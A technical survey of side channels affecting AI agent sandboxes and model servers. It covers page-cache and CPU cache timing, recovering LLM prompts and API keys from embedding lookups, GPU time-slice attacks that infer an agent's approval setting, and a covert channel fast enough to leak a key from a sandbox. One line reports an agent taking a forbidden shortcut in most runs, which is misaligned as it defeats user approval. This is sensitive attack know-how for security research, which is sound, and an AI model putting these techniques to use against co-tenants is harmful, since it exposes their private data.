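Neela and colleagues also found a quick way for an ordinary program to remove a page from the cache, which cut one round of an earlier attack from about two seconds to a few microseconds. They used it to identify which of 100 popular websites Firefox was loading, based on which parts of a Firefox library were in use. The F1 score was 0.905 with `cachestat` and 0.881 with timed reads. It fell to 0.379 when the attacker had to time its reads and also clear the cache by filling memory. Restricting the calls that report on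 the cache therefore achieves little while programs can still remove pages quickly. As in other tests of this type, the attacker knew that the site was one of the 100.

They then tried the attack between Docker containers. Docker's default settings block `cachestat`, but the attacking container could still remove pages and time its reads. It watched a library that command shells load when they start. Reading the relevant pages took about 350,000 processor cycles when the neighbour was idle and about 4,000 after the neighbour launched a shell. The attacker detected all five launches. This shows that the signal crosses between containers, but five launches don't establish an error rate. Other programs may use the same library, and one user opening several terminals would look like several launches.

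### Timing across containers and virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel and page cache, but this may not solve the problem, because its disk is often a file on the host, and Gruss and colleagues had already noted that the host may cache that file's contents too. In *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage*, Abudraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signal survives under Docker, gVisor, full virtual machines run by QEMU/KVM, and Kata Containers, which puts each container in a small virtual machine. Kata can use several programs to run its virtual machines, and the researchers tried QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker.

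The basic experiment timed a sandbox reading a page. In the "cold" case, no other sandbox had touched the page since the researchers cleared the cache. In the "primed" case, a second sandbox had read it first. If the primed read was faster, information had crossed the boundary between the sandboxes. The researchers took 10,000 measurements of each kind for most environments and 200 for virtual disks. The last column of the table gives the average cold time divided by the average primed time where they published it.

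| Where the sandbox gets its files | Tested with | Was the primed read faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Image layers on the host | Docker, gVisor | Yes |
| A host folder made available to the virtual machine | Kata with QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor | Yes |
| A disk-image file, with host caching | QEMU/KVM | Yes |
| A disk-image file, bypassing the host's cache | QEMU/KVM | No |
| A virtual disk stored in ordinary host files, with host caching | Kata with all three programs | Yes, 1.70 to 2.84 |
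| The same, bypassing the host's cache | Kata with all three programs | Not consistently, 0.79 to 1.03 |
| A virtual disk stored directly on a physical device | Kata with all three programs | Not consistently, 0.89 to 1.03 |

Firecracker is the clearest example because three of these rows use the same kind of microVM and differ only in the storage beneath it. With a virtual disk in ordinary cached files, the average read took 551,000 cycles cold and 308,000 primed, a ratio of 1.79. The ratio dropped to 1.03 when the host bypassed its cache for those files, and it was 0.98 with a physical device.

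This is because the host identifies a cached page by the file or device it was read through and its position there. Two microVMs that start from the same image can share unchanged blocks of storage. If those blocks are in an ordinary host file, both microVMs read the same position in the same file, so one can use a page that the other has already loaded. If the blocks are directly on a physical device, each microVM reads them through its own virtual device, and the host caches the data separately for each, even if it comes from the same place on the disk. The leak therefore requires the two sandboxes to share storage and to reach it through something that the host caches once for both.

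gVisor leaks for a similar reason. It answers the sandbox's system calls itself, which keeps programs from asking the host kernel about the cache, but it still reads the image's files from the host. A program inside can time those reads even though `mincore` is unavailable.

So knowing a product's name, or even its type of isolation, is not enough to tell whether its page cache leaks. e2b passed all 28 of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's probes, but none of them tested cache timing. Abudraham and colleagues tested Firecracker, which e2b uses, only as part of Kata. Finding out whether e2b's page cache leaks would require examining how a particular installation stores its disks.

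The results for the safer storage paths are encouraging but not conclusive. In one QEMU configuration the ratio was 0.79, so the primed read took about a quarter longer than the cold one. Abudraham and colleagues treat this as no signal because the two sets of timings largely overlapped. But a consistent slowdown would reveal the neighbour's activity just as well as a speed-up, and 200 readings of each kind leave some doubt about whether there was one.

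### How strong is the signal?

The researchers built a covert channel to check that single reads were reliable enough to carry information. The sender loaded one of two pages to transmit each bit, and the receiver timed both.

| Sandbox | Bits per second | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 478 | 0% |
| gVisor with KVM | 357 | 0.06% |
| gVisor with systrap | 291 | 1.96% |

KVM and systrap are two ways for gVisor to intercept system calls; KVM uses the processor's virtualisation features. These rates are more than a thousand times the 0.2 bits per second that Ristenpart and colleagues achieved on EC2, but the conditions were easier. The machine had a spinning hard disk, whose reads are especially slow and therefore easy to recognise. According to Abudraham and colleagues, Boskov and colleagues had earlier demonstrated a page-cache covert channel between containers on Microsoft's commercial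 cloud, so the effect also occurs outside the laboratory.

In the experiment, other activity on the host made the signal clearer. The researchers limited the host to 8 GB of memory and ran up to 60 programs that kept reading files. The gap between cold and primed reads widened, because cold reads had to wait for the overloaded machine and became slower by orders of magnitude, while primed reads stayed comparatively fast.

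This finding depends on the experiment's timing. The second sandbox loaded the page immediately before the measurement, so the other programs had little time to push it out. A real observer doesn't know when its neighbour will use a page. Heavy load makes each reading clearer, but it also shortens the time the page stays loaded, so the observer might look too late and miss the event.

### Recognising what a database did

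Abudraham and colleagues also tested whether the cache could reveal what an application was doing. They set up a WordPress website with a MySQL database and chose six actions: logging in, logging out, requesting a password reset, viewing the home page, publishing a post and adding a user. Each action makes MySQL run somewhat different code, which loads different pages of its program file. The observer looked only at that file, not at the data in the database.

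The researchers first performed each action 30 times and recorded how often each page ended up in the cache. For action $a$ and page $i$, call this fraction $p_{a,i}$. They then tested the classifier 50 times per action. In each test, the classifier checked which pages were in the cache and chose the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{cached}} \log p_{a,i} \; + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{not cached}} \log(1-p_{a,i}).$$

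If a page appeared in 27 of the 30 recordings for publishing a post and 3 of the 30 for logging out, finding it in the cache multiplies the odds of publishing versus logging out by nine. The formula adds up such evidence as if the pages were independent, but they aren't entirely, since one part of a program often calls another. The score can therefore exaggerate the certainty of the answer.

Guessing would give the correct action 16.7% of the time.

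| Action | Docker | gVisor with systrap | gVisor with KVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log out | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Publish a post | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| View the home page | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| Request a password reset | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Log in | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Add a user | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| **Average** | **99.7%** | **97.7%** | **49.7%** |

The Docker result is an upper limit because the researchers used administrator rights to clear the cache and `mincore` to read its state. In the gVisor tests, they inferred the cache's state from timing and cleared it by filling memory, which requires no special rights. But the program that filled the memory ran in an ordinary container, so these tests don't show that an attacker confined entirely to gVisor could do the same.

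The classifier averaged 49.7% for gVisor with KVM, but it recognised two actions every time and did worse than guessing on three others. It was wrong in 151 of the 300 tests, and the published accuracies don't show which wrong answers it gave. If half of them were "publish a post", the classifier would have been right only about 40% of the time when it gave that answer, even though the table lists 100% for that action. The scoring may have contributed to the uneven results, because under gVisor the researchers scored each action on a different selection of pages, and a selection of very predictable pages can score well regardless of what happened.

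The observer also had considerable help, because it knew the six possible actions and could practise on the same version of the database program. In each test the researchers stopped the application, cleared the cache, restarted the application, performed one action and measured the result. A neighbour can't restart someone else's database before each measurement, and ordinary use would leave overlapping traces of many actions. Abudraham and colleagues fairly describe the test as a demonstration that the signal carries meaning, not a complete attack. They did not repeat it with Kata or full virtual machines.

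### What this implies for agents

None of these experiments involved an agent, so we can only infer their relevance to agent sandboxes. If a service starts its customers' sandboxes from a common image, and the host caches that image once for all of them, an observer could probably learn that somebody on the machine had recently used a particular compiler, test program or library from it. Rarely used software would be the most revealing, because on a busy host the pages of Git or Python would almost always be in the cache anyway.

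The observer would not learn which customer used the software, because a cached page has no record of who loaded it. Abudraham and colleagues had only one victim on the machine. With twenty active sandboxes, the observer would need another clue to link a page to a particular sandbox. The observer would also miss software that the agent installs for itself. For example, an agent working on pydicom would leave no shared trace of that library unless the image already included it.

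The shell detection by Neela and colleagues applies more directly to agents, because Claude Code runs most of its programs through a shell. A neighbour that noticed each new shell could record when individual tool calls happened. But the quick method of removing a page from the cache fails while any running program has it mapped into memory. If the agent kept one shell open throughout its session, or if another sandbox on the host always had one open, the page would stay in the cache and the neighbour would see no change.

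MicroVMs should reveal less of an agent's later activity, even with an unfavourable storage path. After the first read of a page, the microVM's kernel usually has it in its own cache and doesn't read it from the host again, so an observer would mainly see the first use of each program. In a service that creates a fresh microVM for every task, though, those first uses may distinguish one task from another.

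Starting every customer from the same image hides differences in start-up time that could identify a project, but it also gives customers as many files in common as possible. The operator can avoid this trade-off by using a storage path that does not share cached pages.

Shared storage can also leak information outside the page cache. *I Know What You Sync* (2024) describes how one container can detect another starting and stopping if both use the same disk partition. The observer repeatedly asks the system to write pending changes to disk. Each request must wait while the system attaches or detaches the other container's files, because these operations need the same lock. In the demonstration, a container that did nothing but sleep for three seconds caused one delay when it started and another when it stopped.

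The interval between the two delays gives the container's running time. In Hong's comparison of agent frameworks, running time depended more on the task than peak memory or processor time did, so even this crude measurement could help narrow down what an agent was doing. The measurement would be most useful against a service that starts a new container for each task. If one container served a user all day, the observer would learn only when work began and ended.

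## What can a neighbour learn by timing its own use of the processor?

A neighbour can detect activity by running the same small piece of work repeatedly and timing each repetition. The repetitions slow down when another program competes for the same part of the processor. Hiding the files in `/proc` doesn't prevent this, because the neighbour times only its own work and doesn't need the disk or any system file. Researchers have used such measurements to recognise websites and to recover text a language model was generating, but the most detailed results needed an attacker much closer to its target than a typical cloud neighbour is.

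### Contention and two ways to read a cache

A processor contains several cores, each of which can run its own program. Many processors let one core run two programs at once (simultaneous multithreading), so the operating system lists each physical core as two logical ones. Two programs on the same physical core compete for its arithmetic units, internal buffers and smallest caches. Programs on different cores compete for less, mainly the last-level cache and the path to main memory.

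The simplest timing measurement gives the observer one number per repetition, the amount by which its work slowed down. That number combines everyone's activity, as do the machine-wide memory figures. Caches allow more precise measurements. A cache holds data in small blocks called lines, usually 64 bytes each, and two methods can show which lines, or groups of lines, another program has used.

Flush+Reload requires memory that the observer and the victim share, which is common because programs that use the same library file normally read one physical copy of it. The observer removes a line of the shared copy from the caches, waits, and times its own read of that line. A fast read means that some program has used the line in the meantime. Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, measured about 100 processor cycles for a line in the cache and 370 for one that was not. The page-cache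 attacks use the same principle, but Flush+Reload lets the observer distinguish 64-byte pieces of a file instead of 4,096-byte pages, and each reading takes a fraction of a microsecond.

Prime+Probe works without shared memory. A cache has a fixed number of sets, each holding a few lines, and a line's address determines its set. On the laptop used in *Detokenization Leaks*, the smallest data cache had 64 sets of eight lines. The observer fills a set with its own data, waits, and reads the data back. If a read is slow, another program has probably pushed out one of those lines.

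The observer then knows which set was used, but not which address. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, about 134 million byte addresses belong to each of those 64 sets, and a program that uses any of them can produce the same reading. Prime+Probe is therefore much noisier than Flush+Reload.

### Recognising websites

Jana and Shmatikov recognised websites from memory figures, and researchers now also use website recognition to test processor channels. In *IdleLeak* (2024), Rauscher, Kogler and colleagues recognised websites from inside a virtual machine. Some recent Intel processors let any program put its logical core into a light sleep for a set time. The sleep ends early if the core receives an interrupt, for example because the network card has new data. A program that repeatedly enters this sleep and records when it ends can thus record when interrupts arrive, and loading a web page produces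 a characteristic series of them.

The observer in the virtual machine tried to recognise which of 100 popular websites the host was visiting. Its F1 score was 0.931 when the site had to be one of the 100, and 0.852 when the test also included other sites. It scored 0.902 at recognising which of 20 YouTube videos was playing, using only the first ten seconds. The observer didn't need to share a core with the browser, because it could occupy several cores and wait for interrupts on all of them.

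Rauscher and colleagues found that activity in neighbouring virtual machines also ends the sleep early. But their recognition scores are for websites opened on the host, whereas a co-tenant would want to watch another virtual machine.

They also exploited reduced contention. When one logical core enters the deeper of the two new sleep states, the other logical core on the same physical core gets more resources and runs 31% faster on average across their benchmarks. Two cooperating programs can use this speedup as a covert channel, which carried 7.1 million bits per second within one operating system and 46,300 between virtual machines. Even at the lower rate, a program could send a typical API key out of a sandbox in well under a second.

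An agent that browses the web in a real browser resembles the victims in these experiments. The browser loads the same scripts and images for an agent as for a person, so it should produce similar bursts of activity. In some ways the agent may be an easier target. A hosted service probably gives all its customers the same browser version on the same type of machine, so an attacker could rent a sandbox and record training examples under nearly identical conditions. The pauses while the model chooses its next action would also help the attacker separate one page from the next.

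Other differences make the attack harder. Many agents fetch only a page's text or query a search service, which leaves out most of the activity that makes websites recognisable. Agents also follow links deep into sites, while the usual tests cover front pages. Rauscher and colleagues could also measure the interval between keystrokes, but this would reveal little about an agent because software enters its text. Their experiments didn't include an agent, so the net effect of these differences is unknown.

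### Getting onto the same machine

All of this requires the attacker to share a physical machine with the victim. Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, studied how attackers achieve this in serverless clouds, which run customers' code on demand without assigning them a particular machine. They divide an attack into four steps. The attacker first studies the scheduler, the software that decides where each customer's code runs, and then starts its own instances in a way that suits that scheduler. Third, it checks whether any of them is on the victim's machine, and if so, it begins to measure. The paper deals with the first two steps.

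The attacker has no special access. It can call its own functions and tell from the results whether two calls ran on the same server. By comparing the placements of many calls, it can find out whether the scheduler reuses servers, how it spreads a growing load, and whether it groups functions that need the same software packages. Reusing servers and grouping functions can make code start faster, because the server already has the right files. But an attacker who knows what software the victim uses can request the same packages and get sent to the same servers. This information is often public, as some companies publish the tools they build.

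A simple calculation shows why knowledge of the scheduler matters. If it places each of the attacker's $k$ instances at random on one of $N$ machines, independently of the others, the chance that at least one lands beside a particular victim is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^k.$$

If an attacker's 100 instances are placed at random across 1,000 machines, the chance that at least one shares a machine with the victim is about 9.5%. If the attacker can use the scheduler's preferences to confine its instances to the 50 machines where the victim is likely to be, the chance rises to 87%.

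Shao and colleagues tested their method on open-source platforms and then on Microsoft's Azure Functions, where they placed instances from different accounts on the same machine. This is better evidence about current on-demand services than the EC2 experiments by Ristenpart and colleagues, which studied long-running virtual machines when cloud computing was much newer. It doesn't show that an attacker can reliably get onto the same machine as a chosen agent.

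Services often start agent sandboxes on demand, as they do serverless functions. Sandbox images can be several gigabytes, so an operator has a strong incentive to start a sandbox on a machine that already holds its image. An attacker who chose the same image as the victim might then be sent to the same group of machines, where it could also share the image's files with the victim, which would help it measure the victim's activity. No one has published a test of this on an agent service.

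An attacker also needs enough time on the victim's machine. *Kumo* (2026), which presents a simulator for attacks on serverless clouds, counts an attempt as successful if the attacker and victim share a machine at any point. That is enough for studying schedulers, but spying takes more than a brief overlap. Some of the agent runs that Zheng and colleagues timed lasted only a few minutes, and an attacker who arrived for the last few seconds would miss nearly everything. Several of the attacks on language models also require the attacker to share a core with the victim, which even a well-timed arrival on the same machine doesn't guarantee.

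### Why a model's memory use depends on its text

Before a language model can process text, its software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a number. The model then replaces each number with a long list of values called an embedding. The embeddings form a table with one row per token in the vocabulary, so processing token $t$ means reading row $t$. If the table starts at address $a_0$ and each row takes up $s$ bytes, the row begins at

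$$a(t)=a_0+t\cdot s.$$

The address depends directly on the token. Most models' vocabularies are public, so anyone who can tell which row the software read can look up the token. Early AES encryption software had a similar weakness. It read tables at positions that depended on the secret key, so attackers could recover the key from the software's use of the cache.

The lookup exposes the model's answer as well as the prompt. A model generates one token at a time and takes each new token as input for the next step, so each generated token is also looked up in the embedding table. The software then converts the token's number back into text by reading a second table at a position that depends on the token. This conversion runs on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU.

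### Reading tokens through a shared model file

Adiletta and Sunar used Flush+Reload on the embedding table. Their program ran on a core next to the victim's and could open the same model file, which the model's software had loaded into memory both programs shared. The program checked a list of rows in rotation. A short list leaves out most of the vocabulary, but if the list is long, signs of a lookup have often disappeared from the cache before the program returns to that row. About 200 rows worked best.

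For ordinary English, the researchers chose the rows for the most common words in film dialogue and recovered up to 40% of the tokens in a single answer from Llama 3.1. The list consisted mostly of words such as "the" and "and", which occur in almost any text, and would usually lack the names and technical terms that identify a topic, so the result is less revealing than it sounds.

Random keys were a better target. Adiletta and Sunar had a user paste an API key, which a program uses like a password to access an online service, into a request for code. The key had 32 hexadecimal digits, and only a limited group of tokens tends to occur in such strings. The attack recovered 80% to 90% of the key on average after one exchange. If three to six digits are missing and the attacker knows their positions, between 4,096 and about 17 million possible keys remain. A limit on failed logins could stop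 the attacker from trying 17 million keys, but perhaps not 4,096.

Recovering the whole key took more exchanges, because even the 250 most useful tokens cover every part of a random key only 1.4% of the time. The attacker has to change its list of tokens and wait for the key to appear again. It needed 66 exchanges with 50 tokens on the list and nine with 400. An agent might repeat the key without the user's help, since its control program sends the conversation so far to the model at every step. But if the model's software has stored its results for the earlier part of the conversation, it doesn't repeat the lookups, so the attacker can't observe them again.

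In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered whole texts. They also used Flush+Reload on a shared model file, but they monitored every row of the table and didn't need to share a core with the victim. The method failed at first on a recent Intel processor because the processor loads data in advance when it predicts a program will need it. This caused more than five million false readings per second until the researchers found a way to avoid it.

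A model's answer is easier to recover than the prompt. The model generates tokens at a regular pace, about 100 per second in one example, so a reading between two expected tokens is probably false, and a gap where a token was due probably means the neighbour missed one. Gao and colleagues trained a language model on simulated traces to correct these errors. The prompt's tokens all pass through the table in one short burst and in no useful order, so a second language model put them in order, using the recovered answer as a guide.

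On average, the recovered answers had a character similarity of 94.8% to the originals, and the recovered prompts 82.7%, where 100% means identical text. Prompts of around 200 tokens were much harder to recover because the number of possible token orders grows quickly with length, and in the worst case the similarity was 32.2%. An agent's prompt, with its standing instructions, files and tool results, can be many times longer than that.

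The attack recovered 99.9% of prompts, where a prompt counts as recovered if its meaning is close enough to the original by an automatic measure, with a threshold based on a survey of 100 people. Most of this success is not evidence of how well the attacker could observe the prompt itself, because an answer usually reveals what the question was about. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues gave their second model only the recovered answer, with none of the tokens observed from the prompt, and it still succeeded 95.8% of the time. The observed tokens did help with the exact wording, raising the character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%.

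Whether the attack works depends on where the lookup happens. Gao and colleagues tested ten popular programs for running local models, and the attack worked on all ten without a GPU and on nine with one. Those nine left the lookup on the processor by default, while the exception, Hugging Face Transformers, did it on the GPU. *Detokenization Leaks* argues, by contrast, that when a model fits in GPU memory, as is common, its embedding table stays there and the processor's caches reveal nothing. The default found by Gao and colleagues may also explain why lookups were visible in an experiment by Adiletta and Sunar, who used llama.cpp, one of the nine. The result puzzled them, and they suspected it was caused by a feature for synchronising processor and GPU memory.

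### Recovering text through a shared library

*Detokenization Leaks* targets the second table, which turns token numbers back into text. The attacker can't use Flush+Reload on the table because each program has a private copy. But the programs share the library code that reads it, so the attacker uses Flush+Reload on that code to learn when a lookup is about to happen and Prime+Probe to measure which cache sets the lookup affects. Flush+Reload detected 97.66% of 1.2 million lookups with no false alarms.

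The second part gives only a rough clue. If the table starts at the beginning of a memory page and each entry takes up $E$ bytes, token $r$ affects cache set

$$c(r)=\left\lfloor\frac{(r\cdot E)\bmod 4096}{64}\right\rfloor.$$

With 40-byte entries, for instance, token 100 falls in set 62 and token 1,000 in set 49. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 500 tokens for each of the 64 sets. Even a perfect reading of the set provides at most 6 bits of information, while identifying one of 32,000 equally likely tokens takes about 15. The readings are also noisy, and a classifier that tried to identify tokens one at a time was right less than 1% of the time.

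The researchers therefore sorted the readings into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text. This works because most sequences of words make no sense, so a series of weak clues can leave only a few plausible sentences. The extra information comes from the language model's knowledge of English, not from the cache, so the method should do worst on unpredictable text, such as passwords and unusual file names.

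The examples in the paper fit this explanation. In one, the original sentence said that fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome share some symptoms. The reconstruction attributed them to cyanobacteria and fungi. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original, and it counted this one as a success.

By that generous standard, the attack recovered 26% to 62% of the opening segments of general conversations, depending on the hardware and software. For whole answers, it recovered 57% to 87%. Models with larger vocabularies were harder to attack, as expected, since more tokens fall into each set. Recovery reached up to 96% for code, but the judge accepted renamed variables as long as the program did the same thing.

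These figures come from readings that the researchers recorded token by token and then matched to existing texts. They also tried the complete attack on OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer, with a small local model. The judge accepted 30.1% of the opening segments, compared with 61.6% in the corresponding controlled test. The lower figure is more realistic because it reflects the irregular timing of a live program.

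The researchers tested a real agent but gave it little agent work. They sent it 25,000 prompts from a collection of ordinary conversations and tried to recover the beginnings of its replies. They didn't measure how well the attack could recover a tool call, a private file or a series of actions. If a local agent writes its tool calls as text, the same table converts them, so they should leak in the same way. The method might recover a predictable command, such as one that runs tests, but the name of an unreleased project is too hard to predict.

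The attacker has to run on the same physical core at the same time as the victim, and it must first send its own prompts to the same model server to learn how that server's table is laid out. On the test laptop, learning the layout took about six minutes with 250 specially designed prompts, or about three hours with 7,650 ordinary questions. Restarting the server changes the layout, so the attacker has to learn it again.

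### Images, experts and a power-saving unit

A local model that accepts images can reveal an image's shape through its running time alone. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad (2026) tested models that preserve an image's shape by cutting it into a varying number of tiles. One model cut a square image into four tiles and an upright one into two, and added a view of the whole image in each case. It took about 110 seconds to process the square image and 48 to process the upright one, so an observer who could see only how long the processor was busy could tell them apart every time.

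Adding a count of last-level cache misses, which Linux often makes available to ordinary programs, gave some information about the content of an image. With both measurements, a simple classifier sorted computer-generated images into four categories, such as X-rays and medical reports, with 84% accuracy. Running time alone would have given 50%, because all images in a category had the same shape and the time only narrowed the choice to two categories. The cache-miss count didn't help on an AMD processor with a cache about twice as large.

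Hadad's attacker runs under the victim's user account. On an ordinary Linux desktop, such a program can usually open the user's image files directly, so the attack matters mainly where a further restriction blocks that access. The running time of an agent that works from screenshots would also reveal little, because all screenshots from one display have the same shape.

Mixture-of-experts models leak in another way, because they run only a few of their sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per layer for each token. If $S_{i,t}$ is 1 when token $t$ uses expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, that expert's load over a prompt of $N$ tokens is

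$$L_i=\sum_{t=1}^{N} S_{i,t}.$$

An expert that receives more tokens takes longer to run, and the way tokens are spread across experts depends on the subject of the prompt. Ding and colleagues found significant differences in the loads of 353 of the 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia. Between liver cancer and colon cancer, they found differences in 85. The loads therefore carry information even about closely related topics, but much less.

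To observe this on an ordinary processor, the attacker had to share both the core and the model's library with the victim. The attacker measured how much of the cache each expert filled, or which of the model's memory pages the experts used. Ding and colleagues report success rates of 99.8% for inferring private details in health records and 92.8% for reconstructing answers. These figures combine processor and GPU experiments, so they don't measure how well the processor methods work alone.

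*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no shared file. It exploits the slow wake-up of the matrix unit built into each core of some Intel server processors. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit is fully awake and up to 20,000 if it has been idle for a long time. An attacker whose program takes turns with the victim on the same core can time one multiplication of its own. If it is fast, the victim has probably just used the unit.

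With a small test model that had two experts of different sizes, this revealed which expert had run. It was always correct when the experts differed by at least eight layers. Accuracy fell to 82% for a difference of four layers and to 46%, no better than guessing, for a difference of two. Most mixture-of-experts models have experts of the same size, so the test conditions were favourable and the results don't show how well the channel would work on a typical model.

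Kalyanapu and colleagues also tried to find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Their model stopped early when its confidence was high, which happened more often with texts it had been trained on. The attack was right 81% of the time. They didn't attack any of the agent libraries they list as possible targets.

### When the agent's model runs elsewhere

The studies differ in how close the attacker had to be.

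| Study | Where the attacker ran | What else it shared with the victim | Agent tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauscher and colleagues, websites | Any core of the same machine | Nothing | No |
| Hadad | The same machine | The user account | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Any core of the same machine | The model file | No |
| Adiletta and Sunar | A neighbouring core | The model file | No |
| *Detokenization Leaks* | The same core, at the same time | The library that converts tokens to text | Yes, OpenClaw |
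| Ding and colleagues, processor methods | The same core | The model library | No |
| Kalyanapu and colleagues | The same core, taking turns | Nothing | No |

Apart from the website experiments, all of these attacks observe a model while it runs. When an agent calls a model over the network, as many do, the embedding lookup and the conversion back to text happen on the provider's servers. A neighbour of the agent's sandbox can't observe the memory accesses in those steps, so it can't recover the conversation by these methods. The attacker would have to run its own program on the model server, which a customer who can only send prompts normally can't do.

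An agent that also uses a smaller model locally is an exception. Some agents search a repository by converting its files into embeddings, and if this runs on the sandbox's processor, the model looks up tokens from private files in a table there. Two containers started from the same image could share the model file, which is the main condition for the attack by Gao and colleagues. An observer would probably recover an unordered collection of words, because it would have no generated answer to help put them in order. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, the character similarity of recovered prompts fell by 17 percentage points without that help. Nobody has yet tried this attack on an agent.

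A neighbour could also use Flush+Reload on the tools themselves. If containers share the file of a compiler or test program, the neighbour could see which parts of the program's code have run, in much finer detail than the page cache allows. This might show whether a compilation failed, for example. MicroVMs normally load such files into separate memory, so the method wouldn't work between them unless the host merges identical memory pages to save space.

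The same-core attacks depend on how the operator assigns processors. An operator can block the method in *Detokenization Leaks* by never running two customers on one core at the same time. Li and colleagues recommend having programs take turns on a core, but this would not be enough against the method of Kalyanapu and colleagues, because the matrix unit stays powered up for a while after one program finishes and the next takes over. If the agent's model runs remotely, though, the matrix unit on the sandbox host would usually be idle, and a neighbour would learn at most that the agent was running machine-learning code of its own.

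For an ordinary coding agent with a remote model, a neighbour can therefore use only coarse contention, which shows when the sandbox is busy and roughly how hard it is working. This is an imperfect guide to the agent's actions, because processor bursts coincided with tool calls much less closely than memory bursts did in the remote-model runs by Zheng and colleagues. The start and end of the work may be more useful, since running time depended more on the task than any other measurement in Hong's comparison. A neighbour could probably determine the running time by timing alone if the machine were otherwise quiet, but on a crowded machine it would first have to work out which slowdowns the agent caused.

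## What can leak through a shared GPU or model server?

When an agent calls a remote model, a program running beside its sandbox can't follow the conversation, but the model server may be shared too. Another tenant's program may run on the same GPU, on a separate part of it, or on a second GPU in the same machine. Customers who only send requests may also share the server's stored results. Researchers running a program on the same GPU have inferred one instruction in an agent's prompt. On test servers that shared stored results between users, researchers have recovered whole prompts using only ordinary requests.

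### Taking turns on a GPU

A program sends work to a GPU as a series of small jobs called kernels, such as matrix multiplications. These are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. When several programs share an Nvidia GPU, it normally runs only one of them at a time, giving each a short turn called a time slice.

Kim, Lim and colleagues, in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, used these turns to watch another program. A time slice can vary in length up to a fixed maximum. The observer repeatedly runs an empty loop that takes a little longer than one slice, so the GPU has to interrupt the loop, run the other program, and come back to finish. The time the observer measures is therefore roughly

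$$T \approx t_{\text{loop}} + t_{\text{other}},$$

where $t_{\text{loop}}$ is how long the loop takes on an idle GPU and $t_{\text{other}}$ is the length of the other program's turn. The observer knows the first term and can subtract it. A long series of measurements shows when the other program had work for the GPU and how much.

This attack needs no special privileges, and because the loop uses hardly any of the GPU's resources, it doesn't depend on competition for a cache. Kim and colleagues could tell which of 20 neural networks a neighbour was training with an average F1 score of 94.4%, and which of 200 websites the Chrome browser was displaying with 92.8% accuracy. When other programs were also running on the GPU, the average score for identifying networks dropped to 85.9% if the number of programs was fixed, and to as low as 50.2% if it varied.

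### Inferring whether an agent asks first

PolicySniff, the attack in which Fu and colleagues inferred an agent's approval setting, relies on the same measurement. The setting is a standing instruction either to ask first or to go ahead without asking, and it can change an agent's behaviour considerably. In one group of simulated coding tasks, an agent took a forbidden shortcut in 17 of 24 runs with a neutral instruction, but in only 2 of 24 when it had to ask for confirmation.

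The instruction affects the neighbour's timings through a chain of steps:

1. The server processes the instruction once and stores the results. The attacker starts measuring only after this, so it never observes the instruction itself being processed.
2. When a task arrives, the model combines each of its tokens with the stored results. The same task therefore produces different internal values, called hidden states, under the two instructions.
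3. In a mixture-of-experts model, these hidden states determine which experts run for each token.
4. The server software in the experiment ran each selected expert as separate work, so a task whose tokens called on more experts took longer.
5. The attacker's own small jobs had to wait for their turn while this happened.

Fu and colleagues compared expert use with running time on 24 tasks. In every task, the instruction that led the model to use more distinct experts also led to a longer run, and the difference in the number of experts had a correlation of 0.78 with the difference in running time. They describe this as an association because they did not vary the choice of experts while keeping everything else fixed.

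The attack experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available mixture-of-experts model, on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The two instructions had the same length and used the same action words in opposite roles, so the attacker couldn't tell them apart by prompt length. The main study covered 120 scenarios in six categories, such as deleting data or changing permissions. Each scenario had five versions, which differed in, for example, whether someone had approved the action, revoked the approval, or allowed only reading.

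The attacker first ran every task under both instructions and recorded the timings. For each task, it then timed two requests from the target and chose the instruction whose recorded timings were closer. The researchers fixed the method in advance and committed to the predictions before looking at the answers.

For actions that nobody had approved, the attacker answered correctly in 226 of 240 cases, a balanced accuracy of 94.17% (95% interval 90.4% to 97.5%). Both settings were equally common in those cases. Across all five versions, the attacker was right in 1,093 of 1,200 cases.

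The timing revealed more than the decision the model was about to make. Fu and colleagues could test this because both instructions often led to the same decision, such as asking for approval after a user had revoked it. On the 170 tasks where this happened, the agent's decisions alone would not have revealed which instruction it had. The attacker still identified the instruction in 302 of 340 cases, or 88.82%, compared with 91.98% on the other tasks.

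A control in a smaller experiment shows that the attacker had to run on the same GPU as the model. An observer on that GPU identified 46 of 48 settings correctly. An identical observer on another GPU in the same server recorded timing gaps of at most 0.000032 milliseconds, compared with at least 0.125 on the shared GPU, so it couldn't detect when the model was active. Even when given the true starting times, it identified only 21 of 48 settings, slightly worse than guessing.

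The second control used Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), Nvidia's feature for dividing one GPU into instances with separate compute and memory. The attack identified 47 of 48 settings when the attacker and the agent shared an instance. An observer in another instance on the same GPU detected no activity.

### What the attack required

Besides sharing the GPU instance, the attacker knew which model the agent used, the two possible instructions, and the exact task behind each request. It also knew the order of the requests and which of them belonged to the same deployment, and it could analyse the whole recording afterwards. Requests arrived one at a time, and no third program used the instance. A busy model server usually processes several customers' requests together, so the timings an attacker measured would reflect the experts used for all of them.

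The measurements slowed the agent down because the attacker's jobs took up turns on the GPU. Fu and colleagues compared several measurement rates on the tasks without approval.

| Pause between measurements | Balanced accuracy | Agent's median time per request |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements | No prediction | 2,504.1 ms |
| 5 ms | 62.50% | 3,789.9 ms |
| 1 ms | 93.75% | 7,465.5 ms |
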